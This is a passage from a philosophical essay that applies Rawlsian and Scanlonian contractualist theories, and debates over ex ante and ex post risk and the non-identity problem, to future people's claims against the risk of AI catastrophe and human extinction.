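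Mogensen replies that the parties should treat their choice only as evidence of how many generations there are. They then cannot work out in advance that they are the first. They may prefer to learn that there are many generations, most of them much richer than the first, because they would probably belong to one of those. This gives them a reason to want a long future, but only if later people are better off. In a steady state where every generation lives equally well, they would have no reason to prefer fifty generations to one.

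The post on English suggests also letting possible people into the original position, on the assumption that they would prefer a good life to none. They would then have a strong reason to reject extinction, but Brandstedt's difficulty would return, because every principle would leave some of the participants unborn. A commenter on the post argues that Rawls's theory might instead favour extinction, because it puts the worst off first and some future people will probably have terrible lives. The post's author replies that the difference principle applies to laws and institutions, not to decisions about whether to have children.

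### Just institutions with nobody in them

Rawls's goal of preserving just institutions gives another reason to count extinction as a loss, since those institutions cannot survive without people. He treats the savings principle as an interpretation of a natural duty to uphold and further such institutions. Under this duty, it is clearly wrong to risk collapse. It is also wrong to risk a small group using AI to rule everyone else permanently, even if the people they rule are rich and healthy, because those people would have lost their basic liberties.

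Extinction would violate a duty to ensure that there will be a just society in the future, but not a duty to ensure only that any future society is just, since no unjust society would remain. Gentile and Sacconi report Heyd's view that Rawlsian justice assumes there will be people in the future. On that reading, it cannot also explain why there should be any. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that a theory requiring only that everyone has enough may give no reason to prefer a future full of people living very well to a future with nobody in it.

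Some of what Rawls says supports the more demanding version, such as his description of the savings principle as an understanding between generations to realise and *preserve* a just society. But on that version, if everyone alive freely decided not to have children, they would be acting unjustly, even though nobody had killed or oppressed anyone. It would be strange for a theory that puts basic liberties first to condemn people for using one of them.

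To avoid this, Brandstedt would add "sustainability of values" to the things every party wants, alongside liberty and income, because he thinks, like Scheffler, that much of what people value depends on successors. The parties would then have a reason of their own to object to extinction after their deaths. How strongly they objected would depend on how long their projects needed to last. A party whose work required a century of successors would have little reason to refuse a device that would end humanity in a thousand years.

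## Could future people reasonably reject the risk?

Rawls's parties don't know who they are, so each has to choose as if she might be anyone. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon lets people keep their own points of view. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. This theory, called contractualism, doesn't involve bargaining, so Dora doesn't need power over Anna or anything to trade. She needs an objection to the risk that is stronger than anyone's objection to protecting her.

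### One objection against another

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) illustrates the test with a choice between killing Bob and leaving ten million people in slight discomfort. Bob's objection to a principle that allows the killing is that he would die. The strongest objection to a principle that forbids it is one person's slight discomfort, which is weaker, so killing Bob is wrong. The ten million cannot add their objections together, because no single person suffers the total. People also cannot object that a principle makes the world worse overall, since only reasons about a person's own life or standing count.

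Contractualists compare the reasons that people in a given position typically have, because nobody could follow a rule that required knowing every stranger's wishes. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, calls such a position a standpoint. A driver knows that any pedestrian around the corner has a strong reason not to be run over, even without knowing who the pedestrian is. Anna can likewise know that the people of 2200 will have strong reasons not to be harmed, without knowing who they will be.

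The test doesn't require an exchange because, on Kumar's reading of Scanlon, people owe justification to anyone who can weigh reasons and live by them. Kumar compares this relationship to the one between sisters, which doesn't depend on what either has done for the other.

### The waste and the earthquake

Kumar applies the test to a case that Derek Parfit called the Risky Policy. A community becomes somewhat richer for a hundred years by burying nuclear waste in a place that will have no earthquakes for at least three centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation. Thousands of people born afterwards get an incurable disease that kills them at about forty. Their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed under the safer policy.

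Kumar argues that the policy wrongs later people. He resists the alternative view, that it is bad without wronging anybody, because people usually put duties they owe to someone ahead of impersonal ones. If duties to the future were impersonal, a government could claim that protecting today's jobs comes first.

1. A reckless driver who speeds past a parent and child wrongs them even if he misses, because he exposed them to a risk that nobody could justify to them.
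2. A statement about someone's risk describes her as one of a group. A man who asks how likely he is to go bald before fifty learns how often this happens to men like him.
3. The community can therefore put "people who will live in the further future" at risk, whoever they turn out to be.
4. People in that position have a strong reason not to die at forty, while those who gain from the policy would lose only a slightly higher standard of living.
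5. So later people could reasonably reject a principle that allows the policy, and adopting it wrongs them.

The third step is the most doubtful. Kumar supports it with the example of a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to prevent birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. He says that they still put their child at risk and were lucky. But waiting six months would have produced a different child, so anyone who doubts that the Risky Policy endangers particular people will also doubt that the couple endangered their child. Kumar's better argument is that rights never depend on personal identity. A pedestrian has a claim against reckless drivers because she is a pedestrian, and her parents' reasons for having her are irrelevant.

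Parfit also replied that someone whose mother knowingly conceived him with a life-shortening condition might be glad to exist and waive any right she had violated. Kumar answers that being glad to exist is a judgment someone makes looking back on their own life, while the permissibility of the choice depends on how the people who made it treated the interests of whoever would come later. So the victims of the earthquake can be glad to be alive and still blame those who buried the waste.

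Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that we owe justification to people who will exist but not to merely possible people. A person could reasonably reject a principle that left her with a life barely worth living, even if she would not have existed without it. In a related example from the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to let a man board because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal left him better off, but the airline still wronged him.

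This fits people born into subjection under a lasting bad order. It less clearly covers people whose lives are good but short, as in Parfit's case. Kumar's version does cover them, because it counts dying at forty as a burden however good the first forty years were.

### When the number of people changes

In Campbell and Torpman's collection, Emil Andersson, Gustaf Arrhenius and Tim Campbell accept that standpoints solve the problem when two policies would produce the same number of people. Each position under one policy then has a counterpart under the other, so Kumar can compare how well off the person in that position would be under each policy. But an AI catastrophe would almost certainly change how many people live afterwards.

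Suppose careful development leads to a billion people in 2200 with lives worth 80 units each, while hasty development leads to two billion, half with lives worth 90 and half with lives worth 10. Haste makes every position that exists in both futures 10 units better if the billion people in the careful future correspond to the fortunate half of the hasty one, but 70 units worse if they correspond to the unfortunate half. Kumar says that personal identity doesn't matter here, so he can't use it to match people across the two futures, and he gives no other rule for doing so.

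The critics consider always comparing the worst-off position under one choice with the worst-off position under the other. This rule condemns haste in the example, but it would also let a billion people suffer to spare one person very slightly worse agony. The obvious remedy is to count how many people suffer, but Scanlon set out to avoid that kind of adding up.

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, asks who holds these reasons. They could belong to a type of person, such as "someone alive in 2200", or to the particular people who fit the type. Martin argues that both views conflict with central features of Scanlon's theory. In 2021, Scanlon suggested that objections might come from anyone in a certain position, but said he had no worked-out view.

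Their criticism weakens Kumar's method as a complete theory of population more than it weakens his verdict on the Risky Policy. When an act predictably leaves some people to die young for a small gain to others, contractualists can identify the serious objection without matching everyone in one future to someone in another. They will find it harder to choose between a small, safe population and a large, endangered one.

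### A million children and three vaccines

Kumar gives an objection to a risk less weight the less likely the harm is. This makes him an ex ante contractualist, one who judges people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post contractualists look at the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer, even if nobody yet knows who that will be.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines.

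| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg permanently paralysed | 0 |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 |
| 3 | All survive unharmed except 1,000 known children, who die | 1,000 |

Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the first vaccine gives a child 8 and the second gives her 9.99 on average. Each child's parent, thinking only of that child, would choose the second. But Frick rejects the third vaccine, because it leaves 1,000 known children to die to save the others from paralysis.

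An ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine. If a million children each face a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of death, at least one is practically certain to die, and that child's objection is stronger than an objection to losing the use of a leg.

Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but mistaken. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. The villain will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at all the others, leaving the people inside disfigured with lives worth 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, Frick's view requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each can then expect a life worth 9.62 on average if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view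 you should let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should change what you ought to do.

His objection matters for Dora because nobody in 2026 can see into her box. If not knowing who the victims are weakens their objections, people in the distant future will always have weaker objections than a patient whose doctor knows she is dying.

### A 1% chance, separately or together

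Suppose an AI system will affect a million people in 2200. Without it, each would have a life worth 100 units. With it, each has a 99% chance of a life worth 105 and a 1% chance of dying so young that her life is worth 0. The danger could come from a million separate faults, each of which might kill one person, or from a single failure that would kill everyone.

| | Separate faults | One failure |
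|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | 1% |
| Ex ante verdict | Permit | Permit |
| Ex post verdict | Forbid | Permit, if unlikely harms are discounted |

On the ex ante view, each person can expect 0.99 × 105, or about 104 units, compared with 100 if developers never build the system. So nobody has an objection to building it, whether people would die separately or together.

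On the ex post view, the answer depends on whether the system has many separate faults or a single possible failure that would kill everyone. If the faults are separate, about 10,000 people will lose 100 units each, while nobody would lose more than 5 if the system were forbidden. Any of the victims could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. If the risk is a single failure, probably nobody will die. Curran (2025) points out in *Longtermism and aggregation* that in such cases the average number of deaths never occurs, because either everyone dies or no one does. She discounts each victim's objection by the improbability of the harm, so an objection worth 100 units shrinks to 1. The objection to losing the benefit is worth 4.95, so it prevails.

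The ex post view therefore forbids a danger that would kill 10,000 people and permits one that might kill a whole population. In the abstract of *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska defends treating such cases differently, arguing that only actual people can supply the reasons contractualism requires, so a position that somebody will certainly occupy should take priority over one that may stay empty. This reading of Scanlon is consistent, but it gives developers an odd incentive, because their danger becomes easier to justify if it falls on everyone at once.

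Contractualists could avoid this by refusing to discount the victims' objections. Curran illustrates the consequence with an island that has one inhabitant. If airlines could never impose even a tiny risk of death on him for convenience, they would have to avoid his island forever, and the same reasoning would forbid most of ordinary life.

A better answer is to consider how often people would use the permission. Scanlon's principles are general, so a principle that lets one company take a 1% chance of killing a million people lets others do the same. If 300 projects each carried a separate risk of that size, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disaster, and the victims' objections would be nearly as strong as if disaster were certain. This answer works for disasters that can happen more than once, but less well for a one-time risk to the whole world.

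Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Everyone in the single-failure case would then bear some burden even if the system never failed. This would narrow the gap between the two columns, but how much depends on how bad it is to live at risk without being hurt.

### Fifty cents for an arm

The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, an ex ante contractualist, thinks fair risk sharing requires more than good prospects. As Endörfer reports, Cai holds that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at less risk, and that those who impose a risk must guarantee compensation that reasonably reduces the victims' harm.

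Endörfer agrees about compensation but argues that the ex ante view can't support it. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path with ten million other people. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris, and Jeb loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would compensate him. Before the accident, a promise of $500,000 to anyone injured is worth 50 cents to each person, so people who care only about their prospects would prefer a dollar in advance and nothing afterwards. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to refuse Jeb compensation on the grounds that he has already received his dollar.

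Cai's defence is that a guarantee would spare people the fear of being injured and left without help. Endörfer replies that an airline could pay a little more in advance to make up for the fear. He also considers a general duty to help people in trouble. If that duty required giving Jeb the equivalent of $500,000, the ex post view could permit flying too, and Frick's followers would lose one of their main arguments against that view.

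On Endörfer's own ex post view, airlines may fly over Jeb if they fully compensate him afterwards for any harm. No payment is enough to compensate for death, so people may impose a foreseeable risk of it only to prevent comparable harms. Ambulances may run red lights even though they occasionally kill someone, because more people would die if ambulances had to wait. Endörfer accepts that this view is demanding and might mean moving flight paths away from people's homes.

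Money also can't settle every objection. Endörfer gives the example of someone who fires a six-chamber revolver loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs, then pays for the injuries in full. The stranger can reject a principle that allows this, however much she is paid, because of how it treats her. People permanently ruled by a small group using AI could object for the same reason, even if the group made them rich.

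In the earlier ledger, careful work gives Dora a twentieth less benefit than fast work and four fifths less risk, so it meets Cai's requirement of less risk for a similar benefit. Dora can therefore reasonably reject the fast work unless someone else has a stronger objection to waiting.

### The patient who can't wait

Suppose a woman with a fatal disease would live another twenty years if AI cured her. Fast development raises her chance of a cure in time by 10 percentage points, but it also adds one percentage point to the chance that Dora, a future person, will die sixty years early. On average, delay would shorten the patient's life by two years, while fast development would shorten Dora's by 0.6 years. On the ex ante view, the patient's objection to delay is therefore stronger than Dora's objection to the risk.

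The ex post view doesn't necessarily favour her more. The cure is also a single event, because AI either finds it in time or doesn't, so contractualists who discount Dora's death to 1% should discount the patient's death to 10%. But the result depends heavily on the size of the risk. The two objections are equally strong when the added risk to Dora is about 3.3%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Dora would lose three years on average and her objection would be stronger.

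These figures cover only two options, fast and slow development. If developers could build systems for medical research without building the most dangerous ones, the patient could keep much of her chance and Dora could avoid much of her risk. Scanlon's test requires comparing a principle with every alternative, so developers can't defend haste by showing that it is better than doing nothing.

People who would only lose money have a weaker case. On Jones's valuation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. If a delay cost a worker $2,000 a year for ten years, she would lose $20,000, and she can't add her colleagues' losses to her own. But if the risk to each later person were one in a thousand, avoiding it would be worth $10,000, and the worker's objection would be stronger. For very poor people, a delay might also mean years without decent medical care, which would make their objections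 more like the patient's.

### Donors and developers

Some contractualists conclude that people in the far future have little claim on our help. Curran imagines Arthur, who can pay either to save ten dying patients or to fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that kills a hundred million people. On average it would save fifty lives, but Curran argues that Arthur must save the patients.

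On the ex ante view, each patient faces almost certain death, while each of the hundred million would gain only a five-in-ten-million better chance of survival. Some contractualists allow people to add up objections if they are serious enough compared with the strongest one. Curran replies that tiny risks are not serious enough, since a man who sees a child choking across the street should cross to help even at a tiny risk of being run over. The ex post view doesn't help either, because Arthur can be nearly certain that the research will save nobody.

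Curran sets aside the non-identity problem and argues that future people have weak claims because we can do so little for each of them with any confidence. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* likewise concludes that contractualism generally favours helping very poor people alive now, even when protecting future people would do more good on average. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets.

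This may count against contractualism instead. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million. It seems absurd that a government must treat one sick man rather than make the city safe. She replies that governments can justify a whole programme of defences against floods, earthquakes and eruptions, because such a programme will almost certainly save somebody. She doubts that anyone could carry out enough projects against far-future catastrophes to be equally confident of saving somebody. She also admits that a programme's success could be used to justify useless projects within it, and that a 70% chance of saving lives should surely matter.

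Arthur, though, didn't create the danger. A company whose AI system would impose a 1% risk on each later person can remove all of that risk by not building the system, a reduction 20,000 times larger than the one Arthur can buy. Under contractualism, it may therefore be acceptable for a donor to ignore AI safety but wrong for a developer to do so.

### Who can object to extinction?

If AI kills everyone in 2200, Dora is among the dead, and her objection is as strong as in any other fatal disaster. The people who would have been born afterwards don't strengthen it, because Finneron-Burns excludes merely possible people and Kumar leaves any interest in coming into existence out of his standpoints. Kumar does say that a risky choice can be wrong even if nobody lives to suffer from it. For example, a company could act wrongly by endangering the people of 2200 even if an unrelated plague then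 kills their ancestors and they never exist, but this doesn't give anyone an objection to never being born.

Strictly applied, the test also makes extinction no worse than a disaster that kills a thousand people, since the strongest objection any one person could make is the same in both cases. Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally strong objections. This would make killing ten billion people worse than killing a thousand, but it would still give no weight to the trillions who might have followed.

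That leaves the objections of people who are alive when humanity ends. If AI made everyone infertile and killed nobody, people who wanted children could object, as could those who would grow old with no younger people to care for them and, as Scheffler's cases suggest, those whose work depended on successors. These complaints are serious, but a dying person's may be stronger. Suppose the only cure for a fatal disease also made the whole human race sterile. A patient with the disease could reasonably reject a principle that withheld the cure, unless people have more reason to mind the end of humanity than their own deaths.

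Scanlon could answer that his test covers only what people owe to each other, and that ending humanity might be wrong for other reasons, such as the loss of so much that is good. He suggested something similar in 2021 about the non-identity problem. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell object that if the amount of good matters in that case, it should matter in every case. The slight discomfort of enough people could then outweigh Bob's life. A contractualist might let the total good count only where nobody has a personal objection, but then the dying patient's objection would still be enough to justify ending the human race.
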